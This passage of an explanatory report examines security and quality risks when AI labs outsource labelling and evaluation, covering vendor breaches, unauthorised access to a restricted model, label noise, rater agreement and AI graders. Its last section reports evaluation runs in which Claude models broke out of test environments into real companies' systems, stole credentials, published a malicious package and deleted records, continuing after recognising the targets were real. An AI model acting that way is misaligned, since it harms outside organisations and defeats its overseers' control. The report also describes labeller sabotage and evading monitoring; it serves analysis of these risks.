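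Breaches at four vendors may not be independent, since all four could be compromised through the same software, such as LiteLLM. A large vendor can also afford better security than a small one. But attackers will try harder to breach a vendor with four famous clients, because they would gain more. A leak of one lab's methods helps its competitors, while a leak from all four leading labs at once mainly helps a developer that was behind them all.

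### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April, eight days after Mercor's intruder lost access, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company withheld the model from general release because it could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working programs to exploit them. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about a dozen launch partners and some 40 other organisations access so they could fix their own software before attackers had a comparable tool.

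Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person and on documents it had seen. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The evidence that the group had access is therefore fairly strong, but the account of how it got in comes mostly from the unnamed person, who was describing their own part in it.

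Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes that explanation. The person had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models for another company, and had permission through that company to use Anthropic models and evaluation software. The group, which hunted for information about unreleased models as a hobby, then guessed where Mythos was hosted from how Anthropic had named the locations of earlier models. The person told Bloomberg that details of this naming pattern had come out in the Mercor breach.

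If this is right, the contractor's permission mattered more than the Mercor leak. Someone without permission to open a restricted model should not be able to use it just by knowing its address, whereas a contractor with permission might have found the address some other way. The person also claimed that the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models, which suggests that the permission was much broader than one evaluation project needed. Even so, Mercor's "very limited" is less reassuring than it sounds, because a naming pattern is a trivial amount of data and may still have helped outsiders reach the most closely guarded model that Anthropic had announced.

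Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It told CBS News on 22 April that it had detected no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). It did not confirm the link to Mercor, the contractor's role or the group's claim about other models.

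The group said that it had not used Mythos for hacking. It had given the model dull tasks such as building simple websites, partly to avoid detection, so it evidently expected Anthropic to watch for dangerous requests. It may have been right. Anthropic later acknowledged in its August post on alignment and security that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but had generally only reviewed a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. Anthropic was writing about models that misbehave, but a person who misused an evaluator's access to make a website would also have had a fair chance of escaping such a review.

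The Next Web calls the incident a vendor security failure as much as a failure by Anthropic to govern its model, and says the weakness lay in the gap between Anthropic's controls and its vendor's. If the contractor's permission covered models unrelated to the contractor's work, Anthropic probably bears more of the blame than that, because a lab decides which of its models each credential can open. This would not apply if the vendor held one broad credential and shared it among its staff. Neither Anthropic nor Bloomberg identified the vendor, so outsiders cannot tell which of these happened.

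The public first learned of Mythos through Anthropic's own mistake, because the company had left details about the model in a database that anyone could read, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The article also quotes David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, who thought a leak was close to inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Lindner also said that China must already have breached the model, but he offered no evidence beyond the ease with which hobbyists had done it.

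It is less clear what Anthropic's investigation found. Its August post describes security work it had begun in early April, partly because it considered Mythos "capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers", but does not mention the forum group. Anthropic's August risk report, which contains lists of incidents according to the security blog rud.is (2026), is a more natural place for an account of the investigation. The incident is good evidence that restricted access failed, but it will remain much weaker evidence about why until the vendor's identity and the scope of the contractor's permission are public.

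### Open documents, borrowed accounts and bribes

Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale AI had kept instructions for clients' projects in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Its reporters read 85 documents, totaling thousands of pages, about work for clients including Google, Meta and xAI. Google had marked some of the manuals confidential. Other files contained workers' private email addresses and notes on which of them Scale suspected of cheating. Scale said it would investigate, and it stopped users from sharing documents publicly.

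Scale's lapse has more to do with outsourcing than the Mercor break-in does. Mercor's freelancers played no known part in the break-in, which could have happened to any company that used LiteLLM. Scale's documents were open because it had to get instructions quickly to large numbers of freelancers, many of whom had no company account. An open link is the fastest way to do this, but it keeps working after a freelancer leaves the project, and it works for anyone the freelancer forwards it to. A lab with a permanent team would have less reason to share documents this way, though its staff still could.

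Vendors also have trouble knowing who is doing the work. A worker who has passed a platform's tests, often in a country where rates are high, can rent the account to someone elsewhere and keep part of the pay, or share it with a relative. The background check and non-disclosure agreement then apply to someone who isn't doing the work. If confidential material leaks, the vendor's records identify the account holder, who may never have seen it. Software like Mercor's Insightful doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a record of activity on a computer doesn't prove who was using it.

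It is hard to know how common account renting is, because both the owner and the renter have a reason to hide it. Most renters probably just want the work. But a competitor or a foreign intelligence service could also rent an account to see a lab's instructions without passing any checks. Lapsus$ claims to have interview videos and passports, which an impostor would need to pass as a vetted expert. If the gang has them, the breach could weaken identity checks at other vendors as well.

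The best comparison for the risk of bribery at vendors comes from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had paid support workers outside the United States to copy customers' details from its internal systems. The stolen data included names, addresses, images of identity documents and account balances, but not passwords. The criminals wanted to use it to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into sending them money. They also demanded $20 million to keep the theft quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum for information leading to their arrest. The data covered less than 1% of its monthly customers, but Coinbase estimated that the theft would cost it $180 million to $400 million.

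The support workers could see those details because they needed them to answer customers' questions, so the criminals did not have to defeat any technical protection. Labellers likewise have to read a rubric to apply it. Pay is also similar, and a bribe of a few thousand dollars exceeds a year's wages for someone on the $238 a month that Sama set as its minimum in Kenya.

Project files are harder to sell than customer records, except perhaps in bulk. A thief can turn a customer's address and account balance into money within days, but a single rubric is worth little by itself, and the buyer would have to be a developer that could use it. The comparison is closest for content review, where workers read private conversations that could be used for fraud or blackmail, and for accounts that give access to an unreleased model. The Mythos contractor apparently acted without a bribe, and said the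 group just wanted to play with new models.

### When a vendor also works for a rival

A vendor can pass on knowledge without anyone stealing a file. After it has worked for three labs, its project managers know which kinds of rubric produced good data and which the labs sent back, and they will naturally use that knowledge for the fourth. Labs also benefit from this, since they are partly paying for the vendor's experience. Workers also carry knowledge between labs. A lawyer might write rubrics for one lab through Mercor in the morning and for another through DataAnnotation in the afternoon, without knowing either lab's name. A non-disclosure agreement can stop her from copying the first lab's guidelines, but she will still remember what she learned from them.

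The labs' conduct suggests that they take this risk seriously. When Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in June 2025, Reuters reported that Google, then Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. Its reason was that a competitor would own nearly half of a company that knew what data Google was buying, even though nobody had accused Scale of passing Google's files to Meta.

The same question may soon arise between American and Chinese developers that use Mercor. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports, citing two people with knowledge of the plan, that the company intends to open an office in Asia and wants more clients there, including Chinese developers. Mercor could serve Chinese developers without showing them anything that belongs to an American lab, but it would still be selling them access to workers and procedures that American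 labs' money had helped to train and refine. The value of that access is hard to judge, because Chinese developers can already hire experienced labellers directly and China has its own data vendors.

Researchers who change jobs probably carry more know-how between labs than labellers do. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic knows why a method worked, which experiments failed and what OpenAI plans to try next, while a labeller usually knows one project's instructions and may not know which lab wrote them. A lab that mainly fears losing know-how to competitors should worry more about its own departing staff than about its vendors' freelancers.

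### Are vendors riskier than labs?

The Mercor, Scale and Mythos cases do not by themselves show that vendors are the weak point. The campaign that reached Mercor hit organisations of many kinds. The Next Web reports that the European Union's cybersecurity team traced a breach at the European Commission to the same campaign. If a lab had done Mercor's work in-house and installed the same version of LiteLLM, it could have lost the same files, and perhaps much more, since a lab's systems also hold model weights.

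Labs have had breaches and leaks of their own. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their technology. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, and the New York Times reported the breach the following year. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied thousands of pages of confidential material about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while secretly working with technology companies in China. A federal jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Ding was an employee, and the material was probably more valuable than anything a labeller could reach. Anthropic left details of Mythos in an open database. According to rud.is, Anthropic's August risk report also disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that labs use to catch misuse, that had gone unnoticed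 for eleven months.

Comparing the number of known cases at vendors and labs would not help much, because known cases probably understate the labs' share. Extortion gangs advertise their break-ins, and vendors that lose personal data usually have to notify the people affected. A lab that loses a training method has no such duty to the public and has commercial reasons to say nothing.

A fair comparison would also have to account for the size of each workforce. Suppose that 3,000 employees at a lab have access to confidential files and one of them leaks in a given year, while a vendor has 30,000 workers and two of them leak. The vendor has twice as many leaks, but each of its workers is only a fifth as likely to leak. Adjusting for size makes sense for bribes and disloyalty. It makes much less sense for a break-in like Mercor's, where the attackers' way in had nothing to do with the number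 of freelancers. Leak counts also don't reflect severity, since one stolen copy of a model's weights would be worse than a thousand leaked rubrics.

Supporters of in-house work can argue that sending a file to a vendor raises the risk of a leak even if the vendor is as secure as the lab, because the file can then leak from either place. If each has a 5% chance of leaking it in a given year, and the two chances are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 9.75%, nearly double the risk of keeping the file in the lab.

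The weakness in this argument is that somebody still has to do the work. A lab that hired several thousand labellers would have several thousand more people who could lose a password or take a bribe, so its own 5% would rise. For a team of 20 evaluators testing an unreleased model, the rise would be small and the lab would avoid the second copy, so in-house work is probably safer. For a labelling workforce the size of Mercor's, nobody outside the labs can say whether in-house or outsourced work leaks more, and the labs may not know either.

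To find out, labs and vendors would need to record incidents in the same way. Each record would need to include the cause (a break-in, a mistake or a disloyal worker), what material leaked, how long it took anyone to notice, and how many people had access at the time. Labs and vendors would also need to record near misses, because serious leaks are rare enough that a few years without one could be luck. The Frontier Model Forum could collect these records and publish the totals without naming companies. The most useful comparison would be between similar jobs, such as labelling by xAI's own tutors and by a vendor's freelancers, because it would separate the effect of outsourcing from the effect of the work itself.

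Even good records would omit leaks that nobody notices. A lab could look for some of these by putting a slightly different harmless phrase in each vendor's copy of the guidelines, and another in its own staff's copy. If a phrase later turned up on a public website, in a hacker's samples or in a rival model's answers, the lab would know which copy had leaked. This method would still miss leaks where a rival studied the files but never reproduced them.

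## Do the lab's safety instructions survive the chain?

A lab that keeps its guidelines secret still needs workers to follow them. Suppose a lab wants its model to explain in general terms how burglars get into office buildings, but to refuse to help a user break into one. The model will learn the difference only if the people who grade its answers apply the lab's rule. The vendor may rewrite the rule before it reaches them, or the lab may change it too often for them to learn it. Workers may also be too rushed or know too little about the subject to apply the rule, or they may paste the task into a chatbot that hasn't been given the rule.

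### Rules that the vendor writes

In July 2025, Business Insider obtained a spreadsheet listing the websites that gig workers could use, and those they had to avoid, when fine-tuning Claude, which means adjusting the model after its initial training. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* reports more than 120 approved sites, such as Harvard University and the Mayo Clinic, and over 50 barred ones, including Stanford University, Reddit and the New York Times.

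Anthropic said it had not known of the list. A spokesperson said a vendor had made it "without our involvement", according to the Business Insider report excerpted in beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*. The vendor, Surge AI, declined to comment on this point.

The list may have done little harm. The approved sites are mostly reputable, and Tom's Guide thinks the others were most likely barred for licensing or copyright reasons. But a list of permitted sources can influence which sources a model relies on and cause legal trouble, so a lab would normally want to choose the sources itself. The Mayo Clinic, Cornell University and Morningstar, all approved sources, told Business Insider that they had no agreement allowing Anthropic to train on their data.

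Vendors have to write some rules themselves, because no specification covers every question that several hundred workers will ask, and someone at the vendor has to answer quickly. But a lab could require the vendor to report every rule it adds, which would cost very little compared with the labelling.

A few days earlier, the business magazine Inc. had found another Surge document that anyone with the link could open. *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (Blum, 2025) describes 83 pages of safety guidance for workers who train chatbots on sensitive subjects. The rule about office buildings comes from this guidance. A chatbot should refuse the question "how do I break into an office building?" but may answer "how do people break into office buildings?" in general terms. It should refuse to write an essay accusing gay people of pushing an agenda, but may tell an inoffensive joke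 about them. A worker who skims the guidance could easily miss such distinctions.

Another rule required workers to mark claims that AI will take over the world as "Unrelated to Safety". This makes sense for chats about science fiction. But a worker who had learned the rule might give the same label to an answer in which a model described its own plan to escape human control, and a lab would very much want to see that answer.

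Surge told Inc. that the document was "several years old" and "purely for our internal research". It was last updated on 16 July 2024, only a year before Inc. found it, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim, although Surge may have written the first version much earlier. In the introduction, Surge told workers that most of the changes let chatbots do more than before, and that anyone who kept marking acceptable answers as unsafe might be "overthinking it". Workers were evidently applying the rules, but this could have been for Surge's own research. Blum names Google and OpenAI as clients of Surge without linking the guidance to either. The document is therefore better evidence of the kind of rules that workers apply than of what any lab asked for.

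### Rules that the lab changes

Sometimes the lab itself causes the problem. Until December 2024, GlobalLogic raters could skip answers they lacked the knowledge to judge, such as those about coding or cardiology. GlobalLogic then passed on a new instruction from Google. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, quotes it: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters now had to review the parts they understood and note that they lacked expertise. They could still skip a task if it was missing essential information or contained harmful material that required a special consent form. One rater wrote to colleagues that skipping was surely meant to increase accuracy by giving the task to someone with more expertise.

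In Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, Google defended itself by saying that raters also judge style and format, and that it asked them to rate only what they understood. A rater with no medical training can tell whether an answer about heart drugs is clear and well organised. But a clear answer that recommends a dangerous dose could score well, unless Google uses the notes to keep such ratings out of its measures of accuracy. Google did not explain what it does with the notes.

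Google maintains that it uses ratings only to measure its systems. If so, an inaccurate rating does not introduce errors into Gemini, but it may mislead Google about how good Gemini is, and managers who trust an inflated score may release a model too early. GlobalLogic seems to have passed the instruction on faithfully, so stricter terms for the vendor would not have helped. Google could have given the same instruction to raters on its own payroll.

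GlobalLogic's raters also had trouble keeping up with the rules. In the Guardian investigation that Casilli reprinted, one said that guidelines changed too fast for anyone to enforce them consistently. Another's time for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, check and rate about 500 words. At GlobalLogic's starting wage of $16 an hour, that cut the labour cost of a task from $8 to $4, but the mistakes she no longer has time to find may never be noticed.

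Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer who joined GlobalLogic in autumn 2024, had less than a week of training. Her managers first told her that quality mattered more than quantity, then complained within days that she was too slow. After two months, a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". One task was to enter details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer, a subject she knew little about. Ten workers who agreed to speak to a newspaper may be unhappier than most, but the Communications Workers of America also lists time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among the problems of American data workers.

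A rule can also lose its meaning when someone simplifies it for workers to apply quickly. In April 2025, GlobalLogic gave its raters new guidelines that allowed a model to repeat slurs, harassment or pornography that the user had supplied, but not to produce them itself. Google told the Guardian that its policy on hate speech had not changed. In December 2024, however, Google had added an exception to its published rules for uses, such as teaching or art, whose "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harm.

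If GlobalLogic's guidelines were meant to put this exception into practice, they replaced a judgment about public benefit with a check on whether the user typed the words first. If a user pastes in a cruel message about a classmate and has the model repeat it, the output passes the check, though the public gains nothing. Raters can apply the check in seconds and will usually agree, whereas judging benefit takes longer and leads to more disagreement. A vendor that pays for speed and measures consistency will therefore tend to prefer the check.

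### Spam and chatbots

Some workers do not try to follow the instructions. Inc. obtained internal documents about "Bulba Experts", a programme in which Scale AI's contractors helped train Google's AI between March 2023 and April 2024. Landymore reports in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* that Scale's staff complained in these documents about contributors who submitted gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT. A former manager told Inc. that nobody checked whether contributors had the degrees clients required, and that Scale once added 800 spammers to the manager's team.

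Scale called the story inaccurate and said it had "clear safeguards" to remove spam before customers received anything. The documents and Scale's reply can both be true, since contractors could have submitted spam that Scale then removed. How much spam reached Google is unknown. Former contractors said many spammers still got paid, which suggests that Scale's filter missed some of them, though Scale might have discarded their work after paying for it.

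Chatbots have made spam much harder to recognise. The first careful measurement of how often crowd workers use them is now mainly of historical interest. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, a dollar each to summarise abstracts of medical papers. They received 46 usable summaries from 44 workers. They then trained a classifier on 320 summaries by ChatGPT and on human writing from an earlier run of the same task. It flagged between 33% and 46% of the workers' summaries as written by a chatbot, depending on the confidence threshold. Records of when workers pasted text showed that five summaries had been typed entirely by hand. The classifier flagged none of these, which suggests that it rarely mistook honest work for a chatbot's. The sample was small, though,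 and chatbots are especially good at summarising.

More recent evidence covers more kinds of work but measures chatbot use less directly. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed some that came from a chatbot. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had. Some of those who noticed none may have missed them, since the paper concludes that nobody can yet reliably tell human answers from chatbot-assisted ones. It also cites a study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research, admitted using chatbots for open-ended questions.

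Asking workers not to use chatbots helps somewhat. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) describes an experiment that varied the wording of the request, from an appeal for the best human work to an explicit ban with a warning that the researchers would be monitoring. According to Velutharambath and colleagues' summary of the research, such measures reduce chatbot use but do not end it.

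Vendors screen their workers more carefully than a crowd marketplace does, but some of their workers also use AI to do their tasks. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, obtained instructions for contractors who review other contractors' work on OpenAI's models. Reviewers may not use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. They have to judge "the overall pattern, not one clue", and they may not tell a worker what made them suspicious, in case that helps the worker hide AI use next time. One contractor told Cox that "tons" of workers in a group of thousands had been caught. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources as contractors, said it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

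Nobody knows how many workers escape this kind of review, and some honest ones probably lose their jobs because they write fluently and fast. For safety instructions, the danger is that a chatbot grades by the safety standards it learned in training. If a lab changed a rule last week, a worker who has read the new guidelines may apply it, but one who pastes only the two answers into a chatbot will get a verdict based on an older rule, possibly another company's. If fifty workers use the same chatbot this way, their verdicts will tend to agree.

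### How far raters agree

Vendors and researchers often judge labels by how often two people give the same one. The raw figure is misleading when one label is much more common than the other, because two people who guessed would still agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each check 100 answers for safety violations. Each flags 20, and they agree on 12 of the flags.

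| | Second rater flags | Second rater passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater flags | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| First rater passes | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The raters agree on 12 + 72 = 84 answers, or 84%. If each had flagged 20 answers at random, both would have flagged an answer 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time and both would have passed it 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, which means their agreement is halfway between chance and perfect. The table also shows that, despite 84% agreement overall, the raters disagreed on 16 of the 28 answers that at least one of them flagged.

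*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The contractors passed a screening test, received training and detailed instructions, and could ask OpenAI questions in a shared chat room. They agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, a kappa of about 0.45 if two people choosing between a pair of answers would agree half the time by chance. A second group from the same vendors, which had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The test therefore did not clearly improve agreement, though OpenAI had designed it partly to find people who would notice harmful answers.

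*BabelSafe* (2026), a collection of safety tests in many languages, comes closer to testing whether people can apply a safety rule that reaches them intact. Ten annotators judged whether each request or answer broke a rule. They were shown the one rule that applied, so they did not have to search 83 pages for it. Their individual verdicts matched the dataset's label 81.6% of the time overall, but only 72.6% of the time for models' answers, which are what labellers mostly grade. An AI model produced the dataset's labels, so some of the mismatches may be the model's mistakes.

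The result can also depend on whose labels are counted. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing preference data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. Their paper, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argues that many people answer such questions without a real opinion, and that the resulting inconsistency leans in a particular direction.

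High agreement doesn't show that the raters are right, or that they are following the lab's rule. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment in which some annotators favoured answers about self-harm that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which is no use to someone in another country. If all the raters had been Americans who liked seeing that number, they would have agreed perfectly, and the model would have learned to give it to everyone. Kappa also can't detect that a vendor has rewritten a rule, since everyone on the project is applying the rewritten version.

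### What wrong labels do to a model

Suppose 80% of careful labellers would prefer a polite refusal to a rude one, but hurry or confusion flips 15% of labels at random. The polite refusal then appears to win 71% of the time, because it keeps 85% of its original 80% (68%) and gains 15% of the other 20% (3%). Its margin above 50% falls from 30 points to 21.

A reward model learns to predict these choices. It usually scores answers so that the difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer one answer to the other. If people prefer one answer 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 and the difference is 1.39. At 71%, the difference is 0.90, about a third less. The chatbot still learns to be polite, but the reward for politeness is weaker. More labels of the same quality would make the 71% estimate more precise but would not raise it to 80%.

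Errors in one direction can do more damage than random ones. In a close case where 55% of careful labellers would want the model to refuse, flipping 15% of labels at random still leaves a majority of about 53% for refusal. But if rushed workers miss the danger in 15% of the cases where they should have chosen refusal, and never make the opposite mistake, only 47% of labels favour refusal and the model learns to comply.

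Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested the effect of wrong labels by training reward models on a public set of human preferences from Anthropic with up to half of the labels reversed. For a small model, the gap between the scores of good and bad answers halved when 16% of labels were wrong. For a larger model, it halved at 33%. With 10% wrong, the usual measure of accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which few quality checks would detect. Errors in close comparisons, where people are most likely to make mistakes, did far more damage than errors in easy ones. Wu also used a reward model trained with half the labels reversed to pick the best of up to 64 answers. Its picks were no better than random, but the scores it gave them kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

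Wu's reward models were tiny by current standards, and the larger one was more robust, so a lab's own reward models may be more robust still. Other training methods may be less so. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that accuracy fell sharply as the share of flipped labels grew, including for methods that train the chatbot on people's choices without a separate reward model.

Real data may contain a lot of noise even before anyone adds more. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in the same Anthropic dataset are noise. Wu notes that researchers and annotators agreed on only 63% of that data, and much of the disagreement may be between people who want different things from a chatbot, so the 39% should not be read as the share of labels spoiled by carelessness.

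### Deliberate tampering

One contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they either chose answers at random or picked the worst one to sabotage the training. The contractor was unsure how much difference this made, because hundreds of other people were also rating answers.

For a large project, that doubt is justified. If one worker in 200 reverses every label, the 80% preference in the example becomes 79.7%. The risk is greater when fewer people stand between a worker and the model. On a small specialist project, one person may write a sizeable share of the data. A reviewer can overrule many workers, and someone who rents several accounts can look like several people who independently agree.

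Vendors can catch crude sabotage the same way they catch laziness, by mixing in tasks whose answers they already know. A worker who follows the rules except on one subject is harder to catch. A lab can limit the damage by capping the share of labels from any one account and by sending sensitive tasks to people who cannot choose which tasks they get. It can also test the trained model against the original rules, which would reveal accidental errors as well, but only on subjects that somebody thought to include in the test.

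### Do review, experts and AI graders catch the errors?

Vendors reply that they have several ways to catch bad labels before they reach a model. The simplest is to add raters. If three people label an answer independently and each is wrong 15% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, found a similar benefit. Pairs of crowd workers had an average kappa of only 0.47. But when an expert relabelled 120 items without seeing the workers' labels, the expert's kappa with the majority was 0.73, and the expert agreed with 96% of the workers' unanimous labels.

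This works because individual slips tend to cancel out, but three raters cost three times as much as one. It also doesn't correct mistakes that all three share, whether those come from the vendor's guidelines or from the same chatbot. GlobalLogic's consensus meetings reduce the benefit, since a rater who defers to a more forceful colleague no longer gives an independent opinion.

Some vendors ask workers to explain their choices, which gives reviewers something to check. Another of Wu's experiments suggests that these explanations are weak evidence. Fifty people each compared pairs of AI answers. Four times per person, the page that asked for a reason showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that labelled it as their choice. They failed to notice in 91% of the 200 cases, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer.

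Hiring experts should help more with factual questions than with rules that require judgment. A cardiologist will catch a dangerous dose that a former teacher cannot, but expertise is less help in deciding how a chatbot should speak to someone in distress. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), which concerns safety testing in mental health, cites research in which experts often failed to settle crowd workers' disagreements and added new ones that reflected their professions.

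AI graders remove much of the chain. Mu and colleagues broke OpenAI's safety rules into simple statements, such as "the answer contains a short apology" or "the answer is judgmental". A language model estimated how likely each statement was to be true, and the training system turned these estimates into a reward. The researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand, to check and improve the grader's instructions. When a rule changes, the lab can edit those instructions without paying anyone to relabel old data.

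The model trained with the AI grader scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety with usefulness, against 91.7 for one trained on human safety labels. A model trained only to be helpful, with no safety labels, scored 95.8. The human labels had made the model safer, but so cautious that it did worse overall than the helpful-only model. The quality of the grader also mattered a great deal. The largest grader judged the statements correctly 94% of the time, and the smallest only 44%.

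AI graders still have to interpret the rules, and they may interpret them differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three leading models OpenAI's complete published rules for its chatbots and asked whether particular answers complied. Any two of the graders agreed about 70% of the time. Their kappa, in a version for more than two raters, was 0.42, lower than the crowd workers' average on TikTok hate speech. Zhang and colleagues chose cases where two principles conflict, so the graders would probably agree more on ordinary ones. But neither rewriting by a vendor nor time pressure caused the disagreement, and much of it came from wording that OpenAI had left open to interpretation.

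AI graders therefore help with haste and frequently changing rules, but they help little when rules are unclear. They also concentrate the human work in fewer labels. If a few hundred hand-labelled answers determine how a grader treats millions, a mistake in one of them matters far more than a mistake by one of several thousand labellers. OpenAI's researchers labelled those 518 answers themselves.

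### Would in-house labellers do better?

Direct comparisons are scarce. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared online crowd workers with local students on deciding whether "they" refers to one person or several. The researchers had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 crowd workers, which raised the cost of 100 usable answers from $41 to $93. The students cost $69. They were right 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for crowd workers who called themselves experts in English, but the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Students are not lab employees, and a good vendor would screen its workers better. Still, the study suggests that people a researcher can choose and supervise may be cheaper than they first appear.

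Other evidence suggests that in-house work has less of an advantage. OpenAI found that its InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other almost exactly as often as researchers in an earlier project on summaries, who agreed 73% of the time. A lab's rules also don't reliably shape its models, even after all its checks. *SpecEval* (2025) tested models against their own developers' published guidelines and found a gap of nearly 20% between developers in how consistently their models complied. Labels are one of several possible causes, and hiring the labellers directly would not remove the others.

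Employees may find it easier to ask the person who wrote a rule what it means. OpenAI's 40 contractors could also do this through the chat room, which suggests that access to the author matters more than who pays the worker. But Cox found that some of OpenAI's current projects can include more than 10,000 contractors, and no researcher could answer questions from that many people.

A lab may also want outsiders because they differ from its staff. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers did not filter their labellers by agreement in 2022, because they hoped that varied data and "the wisdom of the crowd" would make up for less checking. This is reasonable for finding out which of two answers people find more helpful, since a small staff with similar backgrounds might agree with each other and still misjudge the public. But when the lab has already decided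 what the model must refuse, it needs labellers to apply that decision. For new or difficult safety rules, a few dozen employees or contractors in regular contact with the rules' author will probably do better than thousands who have only the vendor's version.

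## How reliable is testing by outside evaluators?

Outside evaluators have smaller and more expert staffs than labelling vendors, but their tests also depend on accurate instructions. If a model's instructions are wrong about what it can reach, the test may give a misleading result or harm people outside it. Evaluators made mistakes of both kinds in 2026.

### The incidents in Irregular's test environments

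Irregular builds simulated company networks to test labs' models. The model must break into a network and find a hidden piece of information called the flag. Labs switch off the safeguards that would normally block hacking, because they want to know what the model could do without them. This is safe only if the model cannot reach real systems.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test and entered Hugging Face's systems. This prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found six runs, the earliest in April, in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Irregular ran the environments used in all six. The prompt described a simulation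 without internet access, but the connection was open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew.

Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular had given its fictional target the same name as a real website. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated company, it attacked the real one, took login details and got into a database of live records. In all four runs the model eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the company was real, but it carried on. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that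 the company had no connection with the exercise.

In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic's July search had missed a set of transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, and the company identified them while assembling material for METR to review. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic also reported in September that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, neither of which the company had mentioned in July.

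Anthropic also changed its diagnosis. In July it had judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning that the models had mostly followed their instructions while holding a false belief. By September it regretted inferring Claude's beliefs so confidently from the model's written reasoning alone. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with edited evidence. Making it clearer that the systems were real barely changed the model's behaviour, and only unambiguous proof stopped it. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. A better prompt might therefore have prevented some of the intrusions, but a sealed network would have prevented them all.

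### What each company could have checked

Irregular built the environments and chose the fictional company's name. Anthropic supplied the models, without their usual safeguards, and a prompt that was wrong about internet access and set no limits on where to look for the flag. Anthropic accepts that both companies missed checks. Before a run, Irregular could have tried to open a public website from one of the test machines, which takes a few minutes, and Anthropic could have asked to see the result. Either company could have monitored the logs during a run, and both could have read the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly afterwards. Anthropic conceded in August that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

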